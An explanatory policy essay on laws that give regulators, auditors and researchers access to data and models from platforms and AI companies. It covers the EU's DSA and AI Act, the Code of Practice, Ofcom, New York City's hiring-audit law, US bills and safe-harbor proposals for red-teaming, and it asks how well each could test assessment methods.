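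The research group AlgorithmWatch has requested figures through vetted access on how many people still visit websites after a search, but it had probably not received them by early September 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported at that time that the group was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, but AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only the request.

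The conditions for access are demanding. In the only published account of a refusal, *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application they filed on 28 October 2025. The regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

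The Commission has enforced the public-data rule more vigorously. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over access to public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists four of these failures: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting data independently. The Commission accepted X's plan to correct them in July 2026.

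Researchers who get access can still receive incomplete data. *TikTok's Research API: Problems Without Explanations* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compared TikTok's official research interface with videos from viewing histories that users had donated. The interface returned no information on one in eight of the videos, including some advertisements and official TikTok videos, for no apparent reason. Random gaps of that size would do little harm to most estimates, but an audit of advertising could miss problems if the interface left out the relevant videos. As with Facebook's missing users, researchers needed a second source to notice the gaps.

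### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Researchers will then be able to apply for internal data about ChatGPT, but they will get it only if regulators start approving applications.

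It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many more people use the chatbot without searching the web. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that an assessment of the search function would in any case have to consider how OpenAI trained the model. Their argument is plausible, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled the matter.

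Even access to the search function alone could let outsiders compare predictions with real use, which they have so far been unable to do. If a test before release predicted one harmful answer in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 real answers should contain about ten. Finding ten would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000, so researchers could check the prediction to within roughly a factor of two. They would still need a reliable way to recognise harmful answers, and OpenAI could object that the conversations are confidential.

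### What regulators can demand for themselves

The Commission and the national regulator don't need vetting. Other parts of Article 40 let them demand any data they need to check compliance and require a company to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms. Companies that break the DSA risk a fine of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have access to all relevant data and premises, and its fee cannot depend on the result. However, the company chooses the auditor and can remove confidential information from the published report. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these audits and of the companies' risk assessments. The library makes it easier to find where an auditor and a company disagree, but it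 does not establish which of them is right.

Britain's High Court has also backed a regulator's access to company data. In February 2026 the media regulator Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands and lost in October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports. Ofcom could use such figures to check the companies' claims about their moderation. British researchers cannot count on the same access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that researchers lack the data to establish independently whether recent safety measures for teenagers work.

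### The AI Act's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act allows much deeper access to the technology. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complies, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

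For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could amount to white-box access. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

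When independent experts work for the Commission, it chooses the model and the purpose, and confidentiality rules cover what the experts learn. They are therefore not independent researchers in the sense of Article 40. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish a report, so the rest of the field might learn nothing about the method even if an evaluation succeeds.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Under the Code, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before releasing it. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable.

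After release, signatories should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where it is available. The similar-model exemption applies here too. Signatories still select the evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria.

The code also protects evaluators who follow its rules. Companies may not retaliate against them over tests or published findings, train on their tests without permission, or delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These publication terms are better than those of OpenAI's embedded assessments.

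Unusually, the code also covers the quality of the methods. Signatories should make sure their evaluations are internally and externally valid and that others could reproduce them. This gives the AI Office a reason to ask for evidence that a test works. But companies produce that evidence themselves, and the code sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum false-positive rate.

### An audit law without enough access

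New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits but gives auditors little power to get data. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, post a summary online, and notify candidates.

The audit calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of one group that the tool selects by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.75. The published summary gives these rates, the number of applicants and the source of the data, but not the data. It does not have to include how many qualified people the tool rejected. The ratio therefore cannot show whether the tool assesses candidates accurately, and an employer can still use a tool with a low ratio.

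Employers and vendors supply the data, and several employers can share one audit. For example, two employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first employer's tool selects 40 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.5. The second employer's selects 40 of each, a ratio of 1. The shared audit would report a ratio of 0.75, which hides the first employer's worse result. An auditor with too little real data can use test data instead, so the published figure may not describe actual hiring.

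For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They found enormous difficulty among auditors in getting data from employers and vendors, and wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They conclude that the law failed to create an effective system of audits.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

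The city's own checks did little better. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the city's one, the city's method had a sensitivity of about 6%. This rare measurement of how well a regulator's method works required a second team to review the same companies, but no access to the hiring tools.

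### American bills and state laws

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none is law. The AI policy publication Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Status in December 2026 |
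|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for certain harms | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

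The SAFE AI Act would come closest to making embedded assessment compulsory. Government evaluators would not need a company's invitation, and they could compare how the same method performs at several companies. But the proposals, as Transformer describes them, would give access to the government rather than to independent researchers. Requiring approval before release could also make validation more urgent, because the reliability of an approval depends on the tests used.

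California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, summarise their risk assessments, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require them to hire outside evaluators or to give evaluators access. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar publishing and reporting duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

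### Protection for good-faith research

Researchers can test a public chatbot without anyone's permission, but the company's terms may forbid some of the tests. The company can then close the researchers' accounts or sue them. Social media companies have done both. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but a judge dismissed the case the following year.

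*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The legal protection would be a promise from companies not to sue them. Under the technical protection, companies would not suspend their accounts, perhaps with an independent body deciding who qualifies. Neither would give researchers more access than ordinary users have.

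Such protection could still improve evidence about methods. A red-teaming study has to send many harmful requests, and a company's automated systems are most likely to ban accounts that do this. If the ban comes halfway through, the results may leave out the most revealing attacks. Another team repeating the study also has to risk its own accounts.

American law only partly protects researchers. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI bias and trustworthiness. It found that researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which the exemption would not have changed. The EU code's ban on retaliation comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues want,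 but it applies only to companies that have signed the code and evaluators who meet its conditions.

### The case for compulsory access

The best argument for compulsory access is that it would stop companies from choosing friendly assessors or turning away critical ones. This is true of Article 40(4) and the AI Office's evaluations. It is much less true of the DSA's annual audits and Local Law 144, which require an audit but have the company hire the auditor, so it can still choose an undemanding one.

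Privacy is a serious objection to sharing records of conversations, because people tell chatbots things they would never post publicly, and removing names may not hide who they are. It is a weak objection to sharing aggregate figures like those Ofcom requested. According to Weller, platforms regularly sold sensitive data to paying customers while arguing that researchers might mishandle the same data.

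Security is a stronger reason to control access to a model's weights than to its test results. A regulator that kept copies of several companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves. De facto white-box access, which does not let evaluators copy the weights, would reduce this risk, and Article 92 is broad enough to allow it. Trade secrets also need protection, but a company that could withhold anything it labelled secret would regain control of the assessment. Article 40 avoids this by letting the regulator decide what may be withheld.

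The burden of compliance is harder to judge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X called Ofcom's demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Large companies can meet such demands more easily than small ones, which is a reason to limit the demands to the largest services, as the DSA does. Researchers also face a burden, because they must apply separately for each platform and meet data-security standards that a small university group may struggle to afford.

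A law may also lock in a poor method. New York made the impact ratio compulsory without first testing whether audits that use it reduce discrimination, and employers now have little reason to pay for a better test. Lawmakers could require access and leave the choice of method open, or require evidence of a method's error rates before making it compulsory.

### Which laws could test a method?

Auditors can apply the calculation that Local Law 144 requires, but they cannot learn from it how often the method misses discrimination, because the law gives them neither a list of confirmed faults nor a second source for comparison. The other laws offer more in their text, though perhaps not in practice.

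| Legal route | Who could run the test | What they could compare | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | A company's published risk assessment and its internal records | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The AI Office and experts it appoints | The company's test results and a fresh evaluation of the same model | No duty to publish |
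| Code of Practice | Evaluators the company selects | Results from several teams testing the same model | No right to the company's list of known faults |
| Good-faith protection | Anyone with an account | Repeated black-box tests | No internal evidence |

The AI Office may soon be in the best position to measure how often assessments miss a danger. Signatories to the code are expected to send it a report on each model's risks before release, and the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with systemic-risk models. The AI Office could therefore check how many incidents came from dangers described in the earlier reports. If companies reported 20 incidents and assessors had identified the danger behind 12 of them, the assessments' sensitivity would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%.

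That estimate would count only incidents that companies noticed and reported, so the true sensitivity could be lower. It would not give a false-positive rate, because a predicted danger may never have occurred or the company may have prevented it. The AI Office could still publish the total across all companies without revealing any one company's secrets, and it would need no new law to collect the reports.
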